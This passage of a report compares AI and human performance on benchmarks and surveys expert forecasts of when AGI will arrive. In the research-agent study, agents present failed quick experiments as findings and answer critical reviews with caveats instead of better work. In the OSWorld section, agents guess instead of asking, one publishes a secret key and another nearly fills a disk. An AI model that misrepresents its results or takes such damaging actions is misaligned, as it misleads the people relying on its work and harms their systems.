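| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Less than 6 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 57.2% with tools, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 20 months |

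Launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because its organisers tried each proposed question on the leading models of the day and threw out those the models could answer. A test made this way begins near zero even if the models know a good deal about the subject, so some of the later rise was bound to happen. Comparing later scores with the launch scores also mixes conditions, because the launch scores were for models working without tools.

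Whether these scores put machines ahead depends on which people they are compared with. On ARC-AGI-2, the average participant scored about 60 per cent, but every puzzle was solved by at least two people. Gemini's 84.6 per cent is well above that average but below the participants' combined result. No one person could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam, since a specialist in Roman inscriptions is unlikely to know much about the anatomy of hummingbirds. A model that answers half the questions correctly outperforms any individual across the whole exam, though a specialist may still beat it in her own field.

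The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model on the same day, so the higher one doesn't show improvement over time. The AGI Society explains that the standard harness treats all developers' models alike. It carries over a record of the model's moves from turn to turn, but not the planning behind them. The provider's harness carries over both.

The standard figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but there is a good case for using the higher figure to compare it with people, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The organisers also found that Astra needed fewer actions than their median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. Any lead people had at these games in March had almost certainly gone by September.

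### How far to trust the scores

SWE-bench Verified shows how a score can be both too high and too low. A model has to repair 500 real faults in open-source programs, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Leading models were scoring about 80 per cent when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. Landgrebe and Smith recount that OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected working repairs.

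About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16 per cent, were flawed. A model that repaired every program correctly might therefore have scored little more than 84 per cent, and many of the failures recorded for leading models may have been due to flawed problems. But the audit also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, so some of their successes were not real repairs, and nobody knows how far the two errors offset each other.

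A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private commercial code that models are unlikely to have seen in training. When it appeared, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, while comparable models scored above 70 per cent on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith regard the contrast as striking evidence that the earlier scores reflected training data, though they grant that the new problems are also longer and harder. Because the new problems are both harder and less likely to have been in the training data, the drop can't show how much of the old score came from memory.

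Other evidence separates memory from skill more clearly. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review, describes a programming test on which GPT-4 did extremely well with questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse with later ones. Researchers have also hidden one of the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question and asked a model to supply it. Knowing the subject helps little here because countless wrong answers are possible, yet Landgrebe and Smith report that some commercial models guessed the hidden option. They also cite a review of 55 studies that concluded no method of detecting contamination works consistently.

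Choosing which results to publish can distort a comparison even if no test question has leaked. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and released only the best. Suppose a company enters 20 equally good versions and luck typically moves each one's rating by 10 points. The highest rating will be about 19 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it their target.

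Mitchell also objects to using exams designed for people, such as the bar exam, to test machines. The examiners assumed that no candidate had memorised a large part of the internet. A person who passes can probably also handle a client, because the two abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in machines.

These faults weaken the evidence that machines have taken the lead in programming or in expert knowledge, but they don't affect every result equally. Stockfish can't win a chess game by having seen the answers, so the strongest evidence comes from contests like chess and from problems that were unpublished when the machine attempted them.

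### How long a task machines can finish

Most benchmark questions take a person minutes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tries to measure how machines do as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues described its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people first carry out each task, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts took. Models then try the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. In a slightly rearranged form, the curve is:

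success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50 per cent, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those figures imply a success curve with a β of about 0.58, on which the model should succeed at 63 per cent of two-hour tasks and 22 per cent of 40-hour tasks. The curve reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about seven seconds, though it is unreliable that far from the middle of the data. The curve shows why a model with a long horizon at 50 per cent can still fail often at short tasks.

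The 50 per cent horizon has grown very fast. METR put it at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Finding the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent requires many tasks that the model fails, and METR has too few tasks that are long enough. The estimates therefore depend heavily on a handful of results and on the assumptions used to fit the curve. A correction to those assumptions in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR didn't consider its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust either.

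A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for two days. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result, and the people who set the times were usually new to the problem, unlike an employee who has worked on the same program for years. Because METR takes its times from successful human attempts, a horizon also leaves out how often people fail. It can therefore show how far machines have come, but not whether they are ahead of people.

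### Open-ended research

People's clearest remaining lead may be in deciding what is worth investigating and recognising when an answer is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities that LLMs can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Since neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the findings or recall them from training.

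An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, except for one software bug that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and were similar to the ones the human authors had started from.

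The agents developed those ideas poorly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses because of quick experiments on small, often artificial datasets, then presented the failure as a finding. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no successful ones existed. The agents also sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. They responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

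Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI will change the world gradually, helped lead the study and might be expected to welcome its result. However, the team published the reviews so that others could check them, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went wrong in much the same ways.

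Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This could explain a near miss, but hardly scores of 1 and 2. It helps explain how AI-written papers have got into other venues, since a company that can produce papers cheaply can keep submitting until one is accepted. Sakana, a Japanese company, entered three in a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Intology reported that a major conference on language research had accepted a paper by its system the same year.

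No human team attempted either question in six days, so the experiment doesn't directly compare people with machines. The original researchers had taken months, but the agents stopped exploring within hours and left money and time unused, which suggests that more of either would not have helped.

AI agents can outperform people when the goal is a number that a program can check. Kirgis and colleagues mention a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which agents have beaten the best human result. The same split between easily checked work and other work appears in mathematics, where a machine can have a proof checked line by line. Humans seem to lead in research mainly where nobody has defined success, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models to see whether that lead lasts.

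### Finishing a job on a computer

People also seem to be ahead at finishing long office tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report scores above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, an older benchmark of short computer tasks. However, an earlier study found that machines took longer than people. The typical task in the original set took a person about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the machine has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's guide, finding the right amounts among untidy receipts, matching them to bank records and looking up an employee number in an old report. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it should claim. One of the records is also inconsistent, so the machine should ask the user about it before submitting the form.

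The best system, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, and the system scored 54.8 per cent when given credit for each one it reached. It must therefore have earned about 43 per cent of the credit on the tasks it didn't finish. Partial credit is a useful sign of progress, but some tasks, such as submitting an expense claim, are useful only when finished.

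Longer tasks were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 per cent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of the models in this comparison completed any that take more than about two and three-quarter hours. The models could operate the software well enough, but they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes. Some also did damage. One published a project online with a secret access key still in it, and another downloaded 372 megabytes of audio after finding that the computer had 398 megabytes free.

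There is also a gap in cost. The best system cost about $72 for each task it attempted, or roughly $350 for each one it finished. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median task for $80.

This lead is less certain than it looks. People tested every task by completing it, but *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't give a success rate for people working under the same conditions as the machines, and office workers also forget attachments and misread receipts. The scores are also from June. In September OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to the AGI Society. That figure includes partial credit, so it doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished. The comparable June score was 54.8 per cent, and a rise of 18 points in about three months suggests that the lead may already be a good deal smaller.

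### Learning from few examples

A child has probably heard or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or about 150,000 times as many. Part of the difference may come from what evolution built into the child's brain, but people clearly need far fewer words to learn a language.

The repairs to KataGo show the same weakness on a smaller scale. A teacher can explain the ring trick to a beginner in a few minutes, and the beginner will then recognise it in other shapes and sizes. KataGo practised against many examples and still fell for slight variations. It seems to have learned to avoid particular traps without grasping the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

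People still need much less experience than machines to become competent in the first place, but after its enormous training, a machine may now learn some new things as quickly as they do. On ARC-AGI-3, the trained Astra picked up the rules of new games in fewer moves than most people needed. It isn't known how well this ability carries over from small games to learning a new job by watching someone do it for a week.

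### Physical work

Driving is the physical skill where machines have the best claim to be ahead of humans. Researchers at Waymo compared human crash rates with those of the company's cars over 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, and found that the cars had far fewer crashes that caused injury. Waymo did the study itself. Its cars drove only in areas it had chosen and prepared for, so the result doesn't cover other conditions, such as snow-covered farm roads.

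Ordinary housework has been much harder for machines. The Wozniak Coffee Test, which is on the AGI Society's list of tests, requires a machine to go into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, the coffee maker, the mugs and the coffee, and cope if the milk has run out. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed to have a simulated robot do 50 household tasks, and the winner scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly completed tasks. That result is about a year old and will have been overtaken, but most adults could do nearly all of those tasks in a real house.

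One reason for the gap is that few examples of physical work have been recorded. People have written an immense amount of text, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while folding a shirt. A robot can learn by practising, but it has to practise in real time, and it breaks things. Simulation makes practice faster, though a simulated shirt never behaves exactly like a real one. These are reasons to expect the human lead to last longer here than in programming, but they don't make it permanent, because companies can build more robots and collect more recordings.

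### What a record of leads can show

A record like this can refute a claim about a particular task. Anyone who said that no machine would ever beat the world champion at chess was wrong, and machines' later failures at housework don't change that. A machine that reliably produced good answers to open-ended research questions would likewise refute the claim that only people can.

The end of one human lead after another doesn't show that all of them will end, because the tasks in the record are not a random sample of what people do. Researchers choose tasks that they can score and that machines have some chance of doing, and these are also the easiest tasks to train machines on. A long run of machine wins on such tasks is good evidence that machines will win at the next task of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that they will surpass people at raising a child or ending a war.

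The remaining leads have a similar bias in the other direction. When machines master a test, researchers stop using it and write a harder one, as they did when they replaced two-minute tasks with 90-minute ones. Machines will fail some tests for as long as anyone can think of new ones, so their failures in 2026 don't show that people will be ahead at anything in 2100. A long-standing lead doesn't show this either, because people had been better than machines at Go for as long as machines had played it, and they lost that lead in a week.

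No list of results can establish that machines cannot exceed human intelligence. That claim needs an argument from principle, such as Penrose's or Landgrebe and Smith's. If such an argument predicts that machines will fail at a specific task, a machine's success at that task would count against it. Results can't refute an argument that makes no such prediction, but that argument also gives no reason to expect people to do any task better than a machine.

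## Forecasts for this century and the record of earlier ones

Whether people will still be ahead of machines in 2100 depends partly on when human-level AI arrives, and several organisations have asked experts to forecast this. The dates they have collected range from 2027 to 2098, mainly because the organisations set different standards for human-level AI and asked different people.

### A panel's odds for 2100

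The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel consists of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports what they said between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year this would happen, if it happened at all.

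The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. If it does agree, the experts' median forecasts give a 25 per cent chance of this happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement, but put the 50 per cent point at 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

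The remaining 20 per cent covers every future in which most panelists don't agree by 2100 that AGI exists. AGI might be impossible, as Landgrebe and Smith argue, or it might arrive later. Governments might ban it, or it might cost six times as much as a human worker. It might also exist while the panel still disagrees about whether it deserves the name, as people now disagree about Astra. These possibilities share the 20 per cent, so none can be more likely than that unless the panel could wrongly agree that AGI exists. The survey doesn't show how much of the 20 per cent reflects the chance that AGI is impossible.

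Nor does the other 80 per cent mean that people will have fallen behind at everything. A machine could meet the definition while the best tenth of lawyers were still better than it, and while plumbers and nurses were still better at the physical side of their work. Someone could therefore accept the panel's figure and still think there is more than a 20 per cent chance that some human lead will survive until 2100. (A footnote in the institute's report gives a different definition, under which the machine must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

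Panelists also had to predict one another's opinions. An expert who was sure that AGI would arrive but expected her colleagues to dispute it would give a figure lower than her own probability. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised an earlier report with this kind of wording after critics pointed out that it had confused predictions about the panel's answers with the panelists' own probabilities.

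In 2022 the institute had run a tournament with a similar question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 75 per cent chance by 2100 but only about 20 per cent by 2050. In 2026 their answers implied about 40 per cent by 2047. The experts had given 85 per cent by 2100 and about 45 per cent by 2050, much the same as the panel's later figures. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the earlier question, and it depended on one philosopher's opinion rather than a panel's majority. Still, superforecasters seem to have changed their minds mostly about when AGI would come, and much less about whether it would come this century.

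### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been surveying researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. It asks some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It asks others when machines will be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* explains that the estimates assume science continues without major disruption. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reach a 50 per cent probability.

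| Year of survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 years later than every task, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could therefore do every occupation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), those who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of exams and puzzles when asked about "every task", and of nurses and priests when asked about "every occupation". Quoting only the earlier date makes researchers seem more confident than they are.

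AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and recommends reporting a range. By its analysis of the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 20 per cent chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The second forecast is close to the panel's 80 per cent by 2100, but it doesn't require anybody to agree that AGI exists.

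For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. About one in ten researchers answered, so the sample could be unrepresentative in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, but Portfolio reports that this one probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. The answers date from December 2024, months before any AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

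Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop came from the passage of time, and the other 19 came from researchers revising their forecasts. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released. Researchers have also revised in the other direction, moving their date for machines that can do every occupation 26 years later between 2016 and 2022.

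The panel's AGI only has to do desk jobs, while AI Impacts asks about physical tasks too. The harder standard nevertheless received the earlier date, 2042, compared with 2050 for the panel's. This may be partly because the panel's question requires a product on sale and a majority that recognises it. The choice of experts probably matters as well. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

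Metaculus, where anyone can enter a forecast, had much earlier dates in late July 2026. About 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the first general AI system in October 2032. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a form of Turing's test, do well at school mathematics and a test of common sense, and explore an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. To count as general, it must also hold up under two hours of hostile questioning, assemble a model car from instructions, and pass demanding tests of knowledge and programming. A machine could do all this and still be unable to replace an accountant, so the 2032 forecast is compatible with the panel's 2050.

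### Doubts about current methods

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling these approaches, though people sometimes cite the figure as if three-quarters of experts expected humans to stay ahead. Yann LeCun, for example, shares the doubt about LLMs but still expects machines to surpass people.

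Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 researchers answered a poll by the news site Cybernews in the first nine days of October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. In answer to separate questions, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only four people (3.9 per cent) thought it couldn't be achieved. The sample is small, so the true share who think AGI can't be achieved is uncertain, but even 10 per cent would be a small minority.

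People who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't necessarily expect a long wait. In the same poll, 52.4 per cent said AGI needed a breakthrough and 66 per cent said it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18 per cent must have given both answers. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 69.6 per cent for superintelligence.

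Experts answered "never" about as rarely over a decade ago. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of 170 respondents, seven said the chance of such machines would never reach 50 per cent, and 28 said it would never reach 90 per cent. Even fewer respondents may have thought such machines impossible, since these answers express only doubt. Anyone who says that experts reject superhuman machines in principle is misreporting them. Most experts could still be wrong about what is possible, and a sound proof from one of the four dissenters in the Cybernews poll would outweigh the opinions of the other 99 respondents.

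### Forecasts after METR's November report

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. The report concluded that progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate, and METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation to make it.

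The report persuaded several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50 per cent chance before 2029.

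Doubling the pace of progress halves the remaining time. If the whole field worked twice as fast from now on, a machine due in 2050 would arrive in 2038, and one due in 2030 would arrive in 2028. METR's estimate alone therefore can't justify moving a forecast from 2050 to 2027. That would require the pace to keep rising, as in Good's intelligence explosion. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at 1.3 the machine due in 2050 would still be more than 18 years away.

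The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting, partly because they ignored earlier signs and are now catching up all at once. Anil Seth also advises caution, telling Live Science that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Feeling that we have reached a turning point is therefore poor evidence that we have, although METR's estimate, if correct, is evidence of a faster pace.

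### Denials and promises that failed

Earlier forecasts went wrong in both directions. In a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, which delighted his critics. This is the best-known failed denial, but it may not have been a forecast. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and hadn't said what later ones would do. He had also been mocking a 1957 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were wrong by about 30 years, so Dreyfus was right to doubt their date.

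In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs might come to beat everyone at chess, but that they would be programs of general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong. He had assumed that a task that requires general intelligence in people would also require it in machines, and many present-day arguments for a human lead rest on the same assumption.

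After Kasparov's defeat in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years, perhaps longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. It took 19 years. His remark was hedged, but it shows how wrong an intelligent observer can be about a task he knows well.

Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but by 1985 they were still far from it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. That quote became one of the most repeated examples of hype in AI, though Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

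More recent records seem to contradict each other. By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and found that four had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had greatly underestimated it, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In his view, anyone who expected what company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

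Both records can be accurate, because they count different forecasts. The ledger collects "the loudest" predictions, and bold promises are more likely to draw attention than cautious estimates. Todd scored people who had put dates or numbers on measurable progress, and the earlier record suggests that machines advance fastest on tasks that are easy to measure. The ledger's one success was an AI gold medal at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent.

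The spring panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos had reached 3.1 hours on this measure. This is only one benchmark, and the experts could have underestimated progress in software but still be right about law or management.

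### How much weight past forecasts can bear

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no clear difference between experts' predictions and other people's, or between predictions whose dates had passed and those whose dates were still to come. More than a third of the predictions said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were made. The philosopher Émile Torres also says, in Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, that polls of AI experts don't have a good record.

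Two of the current dates fall within that range. The panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away when the panel answered, and the date of 2042 in AI Impacts' latest survey was 18 years away. The same habit may have influenced both, though researchers in 2016 expected a wait of 45 years and so weren't following it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews five groups of forecasters, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. The repeated shortening is a warning sign, because a forecaster who can tell in advance that her next estimate will be earlier should make her present one earlier too.

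Armstrong and Sotala's study is better evidence than a handful of famous quotations, because people remember embarrassing forecasts and seldom repeat the many dull ones that were roughly right. Suppose that experts make 1,000 predictions and 300 turn out badly wrong. A writer who quotes only ten of the failures will show readers a failure rate of 100 per cent, and can make either the optimists or the sceptics look foolish by choosing which ten.

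Missed deadlines count slightly in favour of the impossibility claim, since we should expect them if it is true, but we should also expect many of them if AGI is possible but difficult. Someone in 1956, when AI research got its name, might have given a 20 per cent chance to human-level AI being impossible and spread the other 80 per cent evenly over the next 200 years. After 70 years without it, the chance that it is impossible would rise to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 130/200), or about 28 per cent. This calculation leaves out everything machines learned to do in those 70 years.
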